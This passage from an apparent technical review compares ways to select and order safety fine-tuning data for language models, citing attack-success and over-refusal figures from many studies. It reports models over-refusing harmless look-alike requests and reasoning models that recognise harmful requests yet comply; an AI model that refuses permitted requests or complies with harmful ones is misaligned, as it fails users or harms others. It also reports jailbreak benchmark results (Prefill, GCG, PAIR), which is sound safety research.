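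All three models were less safe with random examples from BeaverTails than with no added examples, probably because many of the dataset's answers are like the one about the insect. DataRx considers only harmful requests paired with refusals, so part of its advantage over random selection comes from that filter and not from the score. Balanced selection applies a similar filter, so it is a fairer comparison. DataRx does much better than balanced selection on BeaverTails, but only slightly better on Aegis.

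Two further experiments support scoring examples by what the model lacks. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues ranked examples by the written answer's refusal score alone, average attack success was higher than with the full gap in all six combinations of model and dataset. For Llama-3-8B with Aegis, it was 3.4%, compared with 0.7% with the full gap.

In one experiment, researchers split Aegis prompts into those a model already refused and those it answered harmfully, and gave every prompt the same one-sentence refusal. Training on the prompts the model had answered harmfully led to lower attack success on all three models than training on those it had refused. Since the refusals were identical, the difference must have come from the prompts.

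The score measures only refusal, which is one part of safety. Lower attack success generally came with more over-refusal, and *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation across 21 models between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. The 200 sample answers come from 20 categories of harm, so the score may be less reliable for a rare attack that resembles none of them. Computing the score requires access to the model's internals. The experiments did not include selection by loss, so they can't show how much better DataRx is than a loss threshold.

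Hidden states can also make a model look safer than it is. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that a model's hidden states can still indicate that a request is harmful after the model has become less likely to refuse it. DataRx partly avoids this problem by using the hidden state at the end of the answer, when the model has already complied or refused.

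### Choosing 700 examples out of 40,000

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, found that some reasoning models (models that write out intermediate steps before they answer) recognise a harmful request while reasoning but then comply anyway. The paper's selection score uses internal signals to find the examples where this happens most strongly.

The score was used to pick 700 of 40,000 safety examples from WildJailbreak. The table shows attack success on two reasoning models for direct harmful requests from JailbreakBench and disguised ones from WildJailbreak.

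| Training data | Examples | Direct, 8B | Direct, 7B | Disguised, 8B | Disguised, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 0 | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| Full dataset | 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Keyword rule | 21,566 | 1.0% | 2.5% | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| Judge model | 5,616 | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| Internal score | 700 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

Yin and colleagues describe the safety of the small selection as comparable, which is fair given how far all the rates fell. The models trained on 700 examples also did slightly better on general reasoning tests than those trained on the full dataset, but disguised attacks succeeded against them three to six times as often. Those remaining failures could well be the rare hard cases a developer most wants to fix.

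The comparison also doesn't include a random sample of 700 examples. Such a sample might have produced much of the same improvement, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to the score.

### Why scores go stale

Each of these scores describes one model at one moment. Gupta and colleagues tested the same 5,000 prompts on two models from the same family and got different counts. They stress that a high harmful rate does not show that a prompt is hard in itself.

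Kumar, Smith and Yadav computed their margins before safety training, when Llama-3-8B answered 93.8% of AdvBench requests harmfully. After ordinary DPO, it answered 15.6% harmfully. A ranking from before training may therefore be a poor guide to which prompts are still hard halfway through. DataRx has a similar problem because it scores the model before the fine-tuning that damages it, and the weaknesses that appear afterwards may be different.

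A difficulty score computed without the model does not become outdated as the model trains. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) measures the difficulty of a preference pair by the gap between the ratings of its two answers, and counts a small gap as hard. This takes no extra computation, but because the score does not depend on the model, it cannot be used to identify what a particular model gets wrong.

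The alternative is to score the data again during training, and the cost of doing so varies widely. For 5,000 prompts, one round of scoring requires:

| Score | Responses to generate | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0 | A written answer and token probabilities |
| Similarity margin | 5,000 | A safe answer, an unsafe answer and an encoder |
| DataRx | 5,000 | A safe answer, 200 sample answers and hidden states |
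| Harmful rate | 320,000 | Three judges, giving 960,000 verdicts |

The main practical argument for using loss is that it takes little compute, which matters because self-paced learning needs new scores in every round. A developer could use loss for the frequent updates and measure the harmful rate at a few points to check that the two still agree.

Those checks should include prompts that once had a harmful rate of zero. In experiments by Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, fine-tuning on harmless instructions alone brought back many failures. A developer who had removed the "solved" prompts from the pool would have no new scores for them, and so could not see that the failures had returned.

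## Experiments on easy-first and hard-first safety training

Two studies from 2026 used behavioural difficulty scores to order or select a model's training data, and both found large improvements in safety. Kumar, Smith and Yadav trained models on the easiest examples first, while Gupta and colleagues trained them on the hardest. The results are compatible, though they seem to conflict, mainly because the first study changed the order of a dataset and the second changed its contents.

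### Easy pairs first

Kumar, Smith and Yadav started from versions of LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B whose built-in refusals had already been removed. These models gave harmful answers to 73% to 94% of the requests in each of three benchmarks, AdvBench, SorryBench and HEx-PHI. They trained the models on about 7,400 of the filtered preference pairs. All runs used DPO with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

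They sorted the pairs once, before training, by whether the model's own answer was closer to the safe answer or the unsafe one. Their method, Staged-Competence, then has four steps:

1. Split the sorted pairs into an easy, a medium and a hard third.
2. Train on the easy third, drawing at first only from its easiest pairs and then from a pool that grows to cover the whole third.
3. Replace DPO's reference model with a copy of the model just trained.
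4. Do the same with the medium third, and finish with the hard third.

The pool grows on a square-root schedule, so it covers half of each third after a quarter of that third's steps.

The study compared this with ordinary DPO and three simpler curricula. All five methods used the same number of training steps, except that Staged-Competence used fewer on Yi. The table gives the share of harmful answers, averaged over the three benchmarks and three training runs.

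| Method | Order of the pairs | Reference model | LLaMA | Qwen | Yi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | Random | Fixed | 22.2% | 38.1% | 10.3% | 23.5% |
| Sequential | Easy to hard | Fixed | 16.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% | 19.3% |
| Curri-DPO | Three thirds, random within each | Updated | 18.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 19.1% |
| Sqrt-Competence | One growing pool | Fixed | 18.3% | 18.8% | 4.6% | 13.9% |
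| Staged-Competence | Three thirds, growing pool within each | Updated | 13.9% | 13.3% | 2.6% | 9.9% |

The sequential baseline is the simplest test of easy-first order, and it accounts for less than a third of the full improvement. Its effect depends on the model. It cut LLaMA's rate of harmful answers on AdvBench from 15.6% to 8.5%, far more than the variation between runs. Qwen's fell from 45.9% to 41.2%, but the ordinary DPO result had a standard deviation of 10.3 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

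Staged-Competence also did best against attacks. Averaged over the models, the Prefill and GCG attacks succeeded 34.6% of the time after ordinary DPO, 29.9% after sequential training and 15.7% after Staged-Competence. Over five attacks, the average success rate was 37.4% with ordinary DPO and 20.9% with Staged-Competence. The smallest gain was against PAIR on LLaMA, where the two methods were within one standard deviation.

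The side effects look small. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by 0.9 to 3.0 points. Over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, was at most 1.1%.

The improvement would have been hard to see on held-out pairs from the training dataset, where all five methods preferred the safe answer at rates within roughly three points of each other for each model. The benchmark prompts differ enough from the training prompts that a simple classifier could tell the two apart almost perfectly.

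### Order, repetition and the reference model

Staged-Competence does more than put easy pairs first. It also updates the reference model, which could make a model safer in any order.

Under the DPO loss, a pair has little further effect once the model favors the chosen response much more strongly than the reference does. For example, if the value inside σ in the loss is 3, the pair's gradient is scaled by about 0.05. Replacing the reference with the current model resets the value to 0 and the scaling factor to 0.5. The loss then penalizes drift from the new reference, so the model can end up much further from where it started.

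Several results are what one would expect from changing the reference model during training. The gap between the log-probabilities of safe and unsafe answers jumped each time the reference changed, and ended about 2.5 times as large as with ordinary DPO. Kumar, Smith and Yadav had to cut the training of the Yi model from five passes per stage to four because the longer version slightly degraded the model's quality. They also found that Staged-Competence made unsafe text less likely well beyond the opening words of a response, and they suggest this explains its resistance to the Prefill attack. Changing the reference model would tend to produce the same pattern.

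The study did not include a run with randomly chosen thirds and an updated reference, which would have isolated this effect. The closest run is Curri-DPO, which updates the reference and orders the data coarsely from easy to hard. On average, it did no better than sequential training with a fixed reference, so the updates alone probably do not explain most of the gain. They may explain some of the difference between Sqrt-Competence (13.9%) and Staged-Competence (9.9%).

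Most of the improvement came with the growing pool, which has a side effect of its own. Pairs that enter the pool early can be drawn many more times than pairs that enter late. Let d be a pair's place in the difficulty ranking, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. The pair enters once a fraction d² of the steps has passed, and its chance of being drawn at any later step is inversely proportional to the size of the pool. If the average pair gets five passes, the expected number for this pair is

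5 × ∫ du/√u, from u = d² to 1, which equals 10(1 − d)

The easiest pairs therefore get about ten passes, and a pair nine-tenths of the way up the difficulty ranking gets one. If the draws follow the published algorithm, roughly one pair in ten is never used, because the pool reaches its full size only at the last step. The study describes no exclusion, and every pair eventually becomes eligible. The 2010 self-paced algorithm avoids leaving pairs unused by training on the full dataset for a whole final round.

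Sqrt-Competence trains least on the hardest pairs in the whole dataset, with an average of 1.7 passes over the hardest third and 8.3 over the easiest. Some of its advantage over sequential training could therefore come from training less on hard pairs, as with Selective DPO, rather than from the order. Using each pair as often as Sqrt-Competence does, but in random order, would separate the two explanations. Staged-Competence does better while giving the hardest third as many steps as the easiest, so a model does not have to skip the hardest third to become safer, although the hardest pairs within that third still get the fewest passes.

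### Rare types of harm

Easy-first training caused no apparent harm on the types of request that made up less than 5% of the training prompts, where harm might have appeared if the method sacrificed rare cases. The table leaves out requests for child sexual abuse material, but the totals include them. Neither set of models complied with those requests.

| Type of request | Share of training prompts | Harmful responses, ordinary DPO | Harmful responses, Staged-Competence |
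|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 3.4% | 32.6% | 8.2% |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5% | 36.2% | 4.5% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 24.2% | 3.8% |
| Adult sexual content | 2.1% | 19.3% | 9.3% |
| Political campaigning | 1.7% | 43.5% | 15.0% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3% | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| All types below 5% | 14.0% | 29.7% | 7.5% |
| All other types | 86.3% | 16.5% | 4.4% |

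Kumar, Smith and Yadav emphasise that the rate of harmful responses fell most for the rare types, by 22.2 percentage points compared with 12.1 for the others. But the rare types started from a higher rate, and the proportional reductions were similar, at 75% for the rare types and 73% for the others. The method seems to have helped both groups about equally, which is itself good news for rare cases.

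However, the study does not report where the rare types fell in the difficulty ranking. If most malware pairs were in the easy third, the curriculum did not delay them, and the result is weak evidence about the effects of delay. The published figures by type also cover only ordinary DPO and Staged-Competence. Figures for Sqrt-Competence would be useful because it gives the hardest pairs very little training.

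These types are also broad, and even 2.1% of the training set is about 155 pairs. A new style of jailbreak might have only five examples, with few others like them.

### Smaller and larger datasets

In the study, Staged-Competence with 75% of the pairs matched or beat ordinary DPO with all of them. The 75% was a random sample from each third of the difficulty ranking, so hard pairs were as common in it as in the full dataset. The result therefore does not support dropping the hardest data. The table shows the average share of harmful answers over the three benchmarks, with one run per entry.

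| Training | LLaMA | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, all pairs | 23.6% | 32.9% |
| Staged-Competence, 50% of pairs | 12.3% | 46.0% |
| Staged-Competence, 75% of pairs | 10.3% | 16.1% |
| Staged-Competence, all pairs | 11.4% | 4.0% |

LLaMA performed almost as well with half of the pairs as with all of them. Qwen performed much worse with half, and worse than ordinary DPO on the full dataset. The experiment did not include ordinary DPO on the smaller samples, so it's unclear how much of Qwen's decline is specific to the curriculum. Single runs are also noisy here. Qwen's result with all the pairs was 4.0%, compared with an average of 13.3% in the main experiment, which used a slightly smaller training set.

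Qwen's results were different on a second dataset, with 45,175 pairs from BeaverTails. After ordinary DPO, 58.5% of its answers were harmful, compared with 23.2% after Staged-Competence with all the pairs and 24.4% with half of them. The dataset has about ten pairs per prompt on average, so removing half the pairs may have removed few prompts altogether. For safety data, the number of distinct situations probably matters more than the number of pairs.

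LLaMA improved only from 72.2% to 65.6% on the same data. As the DataRx results suggested, many of the answers in BeaverTails are probably poor, and changing the training order can't correct them.

The advantage of Staged-Competence grew with model size. On Qwen models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, it lowered the average share of harmful answers by 1.6, 13 and 29 points, again in single runs. Selective DPO found that larger models can use more of the hard pairs, but that can't fully explain this trend, because ordinary DPO also trains on all the pairs and its results got worse as the models grew.

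### Training on the hardest half

Gupta and colleagues worked with two models that still had their safety training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They had scored 5,000 adversarial prompts by harmful rate, and for each model they kept only the prompts on which it sometimes failed. This left 2,388 prompts for the 8B model and 2,488 for the 3B model.

Every run used the same training answer for each prompt, a safe response from the model. One run trained on the prompts in order from the highest harmful rate to the lowest, and another trained on them in random order. Both were scored at the halfway point, when the first had trained on the hardest half of the prompts and the second on a random half. After that point, most of the prompts left in the hard-first run were ones the model had failed on at most three times in 64.

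The 1,194 prompts in this "hardest half" are about the hardest quarter of the original 5,000. The random half also came only from prompts on which the model sometimes failed, so neither run included the attacks that never worked. About half of the prompts in the random half would also be in the hardest half. The experiment therefore compares a strong preference for prompts that cause failures with a milder one, and training on a truly random sample of the 5,000 might have given worse results than either.

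Two more runs alternated the same adversarial prompts with harmless requests written in the elaborate style of a jailbreak. The table gives results on WildJailbreak's test prompts.

| Training | Attack success, 8B | Look-alikes refused, 8B | Attack success, 3B | Look-alikes refused, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 91.4% |
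| Hardest half and look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 3.4% | 66.2% |
| Random half and look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 52.4% |

Without the look-alikes, the models learned to refuse almost anything that resembled a jailbreak. Every training example paired a strange framing with a safe response, usually a refusal, so the models never saw such a framing used harmlessly. The 8B model also began refusing more ordinary harmless prompts, from 4.5% before training to 32.0% after training on the hardest half. A control run on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts left that rate almost unchanged, so fine-tuning in general did not cause the increase.

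With the look-alikes included, choosing the hardest half rather than the random half led the 8B model to give about three fewer harmful answers per hundred attacks but refuse 19 more look-alikes per hundred. For the 3B model, the figures were three and 14. Which half is better depends on how often a model receives each kind of request and how bad a harmful answer would be. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the easier attacks in the random half may teach a model to make finer distinctions.

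Hard prompts may offer an advantage over keeping the random half and adding fewer look-alikes. A straight line between the random half's results with and without look-alikes gives a rough estimate of that alternative. On the 8B model, the line pairs an attack success rate of 5.1% with about 58% of look-alikes refused, nine points more than the hardest half's 49.0%. The 3B model gives a similar gap. But the actual trade-off could curve below the line, so the random half with fewer look-alikes might do about as well. Only runs with other proportions of look-alikes would show whether it does.

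Two other details weaken the case for hard prompts. On WildGuardMix, a different collection of attacks, the 8B model's attack success rate changed little when training included look-alikes, from 3.2% before training to 2.9% after the hardest half and 4.4% after the random half. The hard-first run also had its most difficult prompts at the start, when the learning rate was near its peak, while the random run spread them out. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of prompt selection from the effect of prompt order. Each result comes from a single training run, although the agreement between the two models is reassuring.

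### Why the two results do not conflict

Kumar, Smith and Yadav kept the hard pairs in the dataset and trained on them last, so their results support delaying hard examples but not leaving them out. Gupta and colleagues asked which prompts a model should train on when it will use only some of them, and found that the ones it fails on most do more to prevent attacks. A developer could apply both findings by choosing the hardest half of the prompts and training on them from easy to hard. Gupta and colleagues propose a similar curriculum for future work, which would begin with harmless look-alikes and gradually add harder attacks.

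The starting models also differed, which probably matters. Easy pairs can teach basic refusal to a model that answers 90% of harmful requests, but a model that already resists most attacks has little left to learn from easy prompts. When Kumar, Smith and Yadav repeated their experiment on the original models, with safety training intact, harmful answers averaged 2.1% after ordinary DPO and 1.3% after Staged-Competence. Staged-Competence again did better, but there was so little room for improvement that the choice of order hardly mattered on these benchmarks.

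It is harder to tell whether easy-first DPO avoids over-refusal, because the two studies used different tests. Over-refusal was close to zero on XSTest in the easy-first study and as high as 94% on the look-alikes in the other. The models in the easy-first study also began with almost no tendency to refuse anything, and they might do much worse on harmless requests written like jailbreaks.

### The experiments still missing

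Neither study tests self-paced learning. Both scored their data once, before training, so a prompt's difficulty score could not fall as the model improved. In Staged-Competence, the pool grows with the number of training steps, not with what the model has learned. Neither study uses a moving loss threshold or trains on only the easiest half of the data, which would be the closest simple equivalent of a threshold that stops rising too soon.

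No published safety study appears to have done either. One of the nearest is by Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, who used reinforcement learning to make reasoning models safer. They had each model answer every prompt several times and defined difficulty as 1 minus the average reward. They then discarded the easiest tenth of the prompts and sampled the rest with a weight of

exp( −(d − d*)² / (2s²) )

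where d is a prompt's difficulty, and d* and s are the mean and standard deviation of the difficulties that remain. A prompt two standard deviations harder than average gets about 14% of the weight of an average one. Training on this selection converged, while training on randomly sampled data did not.

This result supports avoiding extremes, but it does not show which extreme caused the trouble, because the rule removes the easiest prompts and gives less weight to the hardest at the same time. The published comparison is also a curve of training reward, not a safety test. The study does support Gupta and colleagues' finding about harmless prompts. The 7B model refused an average of 47.7% of harmless requests across three tests when trained without such prompts and 22.3% when trained with them, while its average safety score fell only from 99.0% to 96.1%.

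Some reinforcement learning methods learn nothing from the hardest prompts, even if no selection rule excludes them. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) removes safety prompts with difficulty scores of exactly 0 or 1 because they have no effect on training. The algorithm compares each response's reward with the average for the same prompt, so if every response fails, none is better than average and the gradient is zero. The model would therefore learn nothing from a rare attack that always works until at least one response resisted it. It would also have learned nothing from the five prompts on which Gupta and colleagues' 8B model always failed.

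Outside safety, researchers have trained models on the easiest examples alone, with mixed results. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* ran DPO on samples of 5,000 general preference pairs. Easy pairs, those with a large gap between the two answers' ratings, gave higher win rates than hard ones. In mathematics, *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) split 20,000 problems into thirds by several difficulty scores and trained Llama-3.1-8B on one third at a time. For most of the scores, including accuracy and one version of perplexity, the middle third tended to help most.

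The same study compared easy-first with hard-first order on the same data. Of its orderings, the one based on the perplexity of the model's own solutions is perhaps closest to ordering by loss. Low perplexity first beat high perplexity first in 11 of 15 combinations of model and test, and beat random order in 10. With other scores, whether easy-first or hard-first did better varied. Jia and colleagues leave self-paced curricula, in which the order changes as the model learns, to future work.

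Results on other reasoning tasks disagree too. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) found no consistent advantage for easy-first order over random order in deductive reasoning, with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In *Ladders of Thought* (2026), easy-first order beat random order, hard-first order did worst, and a curriculum that adapted during training did best. An adaptive schedule is therefore worth trying on safety data, but the benefit may not carry over, because reasoning benchmarks measure average accuracy and safety developers also care about a few unusual failures.

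The pool that Gupta and colleagues built would be convenient for running the missing tests. Training on the easiest half would only require reversing the order and stopping at the same point. The 8B model already gave safe responses to those prompts more than 90% of the time, so training on them would probably reduce attack success less than training on the hardest half did. It might also cause less over-refusal, though the random half's results suggest that some would remain.

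A loss threshold would be a different test, because it would hardly rank these prompts by harmful rate. The training answers are the model's own safe responses. If the model responds safely to a prompt with probability s, the total loss on one of those responses is −log s plus a term for how unusual its wording is among the model's safe responses. For a prompt that draws harmful responses 90% of the time, −log s is 2.3. For a prompt that draws them once in 64 times, it is about 0.02. Over a response of 200 tokens, the difference is roughly 0.01 per token, which is much smaller than the ordinary variation due to wording. Self-paced learning on average loss would therefore mostly select responses with predictable wording, and it could admit the hardest prompts in the pool as early as the easiest.

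## Selection rules that keep rare cases in

Plain self-paced learning applies one threshold to every example, so it leaves out a group with high losses until the threshold rises far enough to include it. The mildest fix raises the threshold a little for the first few examples from each group. Stronger fixes give each group its own threshold or a fixed number of places in the selection, choose examples for variety instead of ease, or reverse the rule and give the most weight to examples with high losses.

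### A diversity term

Left to itself, self-paced learning tends to go on choosing examples like those the model has already learned. Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2014), in *Self-Paced Learning with Diversity*, saw this when they trained a detector for videos of birthday parties. The method began with indoor parties and kept selecting indoor parties in the rounds that followed. Their remedy sorts the examples into groups, using known categories or automatic clustering, and subtracts a further term from the objective:

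Σ v_i · loss_i − λ · Σ v_i − γ · Σ_g √(Σ v_i² within group g)

The constant γ sets how much diversity counts. If k examples from a group have a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of 0, the square root for that group is √k. The first example from a group therefore earns an extra credit of γ, the second earns γ(√2 − 1), or about 0.41γ, and the i-th earns γ(√i − √(i−1)). Since √i − √(i−1) equals 1/(√i + √(i−1)), the algorithm selects the i-th easiest example in a group if

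loss < λ + γ/(√i + √(i−1))

The paper illustrates this with videos of rock climbing. Four videos of outdoor bouldering have losses of 0.05, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.13. The easiest video of climbing on an artificial wall has a loss of 0.17, and the easiest of climbing a snowy mountain has a loss of 0.15. A plain threshold of 0.135 selects the four bouldering videos and nothing else. With λ = 0.09 and γ = 0.085, the diversity rule also selects four videos, but they come from all three groups:

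| Place in its group | Cut-off | Bouldering | Artificial wall | Snowy mountain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.175 | 0.05, selected | 0.17, selected | 0.15, selected |
| 2nd | 0.125 | 0.12, selected | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 3rd | 0.117 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4th | 0.113 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Jiang and colleagues used a collection of about 32,000 internet videos to train detectors for 20 kinds of event, with ten positive examples of each. Mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 8.3 when they trained on everything at once. Over ten runs, it averaged 8.6 with plain self-paced learning and 9.8 with the diversity term. On two smaller collections of action videos, the term added 2.9 and 2.3 points. It helped with every clustering they tried, from 32 to 256 groups, though they expect no benefit from groups that don't reflect real differences in the data.

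The extra credit is limited, so if a group's easiest example has a loss above λ + γ, none of the group is selected. In the earlier worked example, the 20 rare cases had losses from 2 to 4. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.5, the highest cut-off is 1.5, so no rare case enters. Raising γ to 1.2 admits one of them, along with five more disguised cases than the plain threshold admits. Jiang and colleagues raise both constants after every round, so the group could enter later, but only if training lasts long enough.

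A much larger γ can also admit outliers. Admitting ten of the rare cases at λ = 1 takes a γ of about 12, which would also admit the first example from any other group unless its loss exceeded 13. In the rock-climbing illustration, a rule based on diversity alone selects a confusing video of a bear climbing a rock. An outlier that resembles nothing else can form its own group, as can the only known instance of a new attack.

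### Thresholds and quotas within each category

Another option is to compare each example only with others in its own class. Small-loss selection discarded whole types of skin lesion because it compared examples from rare classes with examples from common ones.

Zhang, Tian and colleagues do this for images by fitting two bell curves to the losses in each class, one for correct labels and one for wrong labels. They keep an image if its loss probably belongs to the low-loss curve. Suppose that in a rare class the correct labels have losses around 3 and the wrong ones around 6. The cut-off falls between them, so the method keeps the correctly labelled images, even though a loss of 3 would look suspicious in a common class. The method also doesn't need an estimate of how many labels are wrong.

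To test this step, they fitted a single pair of curves to all classes together. On long-tailed versions of CIFAR-100, average accuracy over six settings fell from 48.3% to 38.7%. With an imbalance ratio of 100 and 20% wrong labels, it fell from 43.9% to 20.3%. Most of the average drop came from that setting and one other. Removing a different part of the method, a term that evens out predictions across classes, lowered accuracy even more in those two settings, so training may have been fragile there. In the other four settings, separate thresholds raised accuracy by about two to three percentage points.

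*Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) compares four ways of setting thresholds on images with noisy labels. Class-specific thresholds gave the highest accuracy. A fixed linear schedule, the method closest to a steadily rising λ, gave the lowest, although according to the paper, careful tuning might have closed the gap.

Setting a separate threshold for each category is reliable only when the category has enough examples. Five losses, for instance, are too few to fit two curves sensibly. Also, if most of the answers in a category are bad, the low-loss curve may describe the bad ones.

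A quota is simpler, because it fixes the number of examples from each category. *Learning with Imbalanced Noisy Data by Preventing Bias in Sample Selection* (Liu, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) divides the places equally among the classes and fills them with the lowest-loss examples in each. With 1,000 images in four classes and an estimated 20% of labels wrong, there are 800 places, or 200 per class. A class of 600 images contributes the 200 with the lowest losses, while a class of 50 contributes all 50. The quota guarantees that the rare class is included, but it doesn't filter out that class's wrong labels, which do more harm because the class has so few examples.

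For safety data, the obvious categories are types of harm. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* added between 50 and 1,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the mixture. A language model sorted the pool of safety examples by type of harm. The table compares random sampling with equal sampling from each category, using a harm score from 0 to 4.

| Safety examples added | Harm score, random | Harm score, equal | Attack success, random | Attack success, equal |
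|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 50.7% | 49.5% |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 27.4% | 23.4% |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 8.7% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 7.1% | 6.4% |

Equal sampling helped a little, most clearly at 150 examples, though even there the error ranges for attack success overlap. The pool held only 2,483 examples, so a random sample of 1,000 took 40% of it and probably covered most categories. The scores are also averages, so the gain on the rarest types of harm could be larger.

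How a developer fills the quota matters too. One variant took the examples closest to the centre of each category. At 150 examples it did about as well as equal sampling, but at 1,000 the attack success rate was 8.7%, worse than with random selection. That result comes from a single run, but it makes sense if a model learns the basics quickly from typical examples and gains little from them afterwards. Filling each quota with the lowest-loss examples would probably have a similar effect, because they also tend to be typical.

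Quotas only guarantee a place for categories that someone listed in advance. A quota for fraud ensures that the training set includes fraud requests, but all of them could be blunt. Adding quotas for disguises would help, but eight types of harm and ten disguises make 80 combinations, which leaves about 12 examples for each in a set of 1,000.

Harmless requests that look like attacks need a separate quota, because models trained only on attacks learned to refuse almost anything that resembled one. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) built a set of 1,000 safety examples for reasoning models, then tried adding up to 915 harmless variants of the same requests. Averaged over two models, refusals of harmless test prompts fell from 31.1% to 21.9%, but unsafe answers on safety tests rose from 6.0% to 9.7%.

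### Selecting for coverage

Coverage-based selection looks for variety in the data itself, so it doesn't depend on a list of categories. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe one such method in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's hidden states into many features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often tell what a feature responds to. In the paper, one feature responds to biological weapons and another to the legal implications of copying media.

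The selection has three steps:

1. Find the features that are active more often in safety prompts than in general instructions.
2. Choose the prompt that adds the most new safety features per word.
3. Mark those features as covered, and repeat until the set is full.

A rare feature counts as much as a common one, so the first prompt about an unusual topic scores much higher than the tenth about a familiar topic. The score is divided by length because long prompts activate more features and would otherwise dominate. In the paper's example, a 17-word question about escaping punishment for corporate fraud ranked 8th, and a repetitive 212-word request for help justifying violent protests ranked 18,773rd.

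Li, Yu and colleagues used five rules to select 1,200 prompts from TRIDENT-Core, a dataset of about 26,000 safety examples. They fine-tuned a Llama model that had no earlier safety training on each selection. The table gives the share of unsafe answers on two benchmarks that both contain plain harmful requests and jailbreaks.

| Selection rule | S-Eval, plain | S-Eval, jailbreaks | SALAD-Bench, plain | SALAD-Bench, jailbreaks |
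|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.0% | 24.3% | 3.5% | 19.7% |
| Clustering | 7.5% | 24.4% | 2.7% | 17.8% |
| Fewest new features | 6.8% | 26.4% | 2.3% | 21.8% |
| Most new features | 9.3% | 16.9% | 4.4% | 11.8% |
| Most new features per word | 6.4% | 17.3% | 2.2% | 10.0% |

Selecting examples for features per word roughly halved the jailbreak success rate on SALAD-Bench compared with random selection. On plain requests, even the rule designed to cover the fewest features did slightly better than random selection. Variety therefore seems to matter mainly for disguised requests, which is encouraging for handling rare hard cases.

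The finished dataset has 2,400 examples, half of them harmful requests and half harmless look-alikes. After training on it, the Llama model gave unsafe answers 4.4% of the time and refused 27.7% of harmless prompts, averaged over the benchmarks. Training on all of TRIDENT-Core gave 2.5% unsafe answers but 50.7% refusals. TRIDENT-Core has no look-alikes, which probably explains most of the extra refusals. WildJailbreak includes them, so it is a fairer comparison. Training on all 262,000 of its examples gave 10.8% unsafe answers and 28.5% refusals. The small dataset also did better than WildJailbreak on both measures with a Qwen model, although Li, Yu and colleagues selected the prompts using a Llama model's features.

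Coverage is still incomplete: the 1,200 harmful requests covered 91.7% of the features that a language model had labelled as safety-related, compared with 70.8% for a random sample of the same size. Li, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that such a small set may miss some extreme scenarios. Once one prompt has covered a feature, the selection rule gives no credit for a second, even if the model needs several examples to learn the right response. A request in a new disguise may also activate no distinctive feature. When Li, Yu and colleagues trained the autoencoder further on safety text, it developed features for common jailbreak templates, and the clearest improvement was on jailbreaks.

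### Giving high losses more weight

The most drastic remedy reverses the self-paced preference. Focal loss does this for individual examples:

focal loss = −(1 − p)^k · log p

Here p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, and k is a positive constant. With k = 2, the weight is 0.01 when p = 0.9 and 0.98 when p = 0.01. Self-paced learning with λ = 1 would give these cases weights of 1 and 0.

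Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2021) compare these two weights in *A Mathematical Foundation for Robust Machine Learning based on Bias-Variance Trade-off* and propose a method that combines them. One simple way to combine them would be to multiply them, which favours fairly hard examples and still excludes any with a loss above λ. This would work well if mislabelled examples always had the highest losses. Wu and colleagues assume that a mislabelled example is always very hard, but in the skin lesion data many mislabelled images had lower losses than correctly labelled images of rare classes.

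Focal loss by itself is vulnerable to wrong labels because they can look like the hardest examples. In ordinary training, a wrong label that the model gives a probability of 0.01 contributes about 44 times as much loss as a right label that it gives a probability of 0.9. With focal loss and k = 2, the ratio is about 4,300.

Worst-group training works on whole groups. It minimises

max over groups g of (average loss in g)

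In the worked example, the common cases have an average loss of 0.5, the disguised cases 1.5 and the rare cases 3. The objective is therefore 3, and at first only the 20 rare cases affect training. Wrong labels do the most damage when they fall in a small group. If five of the 20 rare cases had wrong labels, the model could lower the loss on the other 15 to 0.1 while the five stayed at 4. The group's average would still be about 1.1, more than twice that of the common cases, so training would keep pushing the model to memorise the five wrong labels.

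A developer who doesn't know the groups can average over the worst few percent of examples instead. This average is called conditional value at risk, or CVaR. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, write it as

CVaR_α = min over η of { η + (1/α) · average of max(loss − η, 0) }

where α is the share of examples to average over. The best η is the loss that only a share α of the examples exceeds. Examples below η contribute nothing to the gradient, which makes this a mirror image of self-paced learning. For any threshold λ,

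loss = min(loss, λ) + max(loss − λ, 0)

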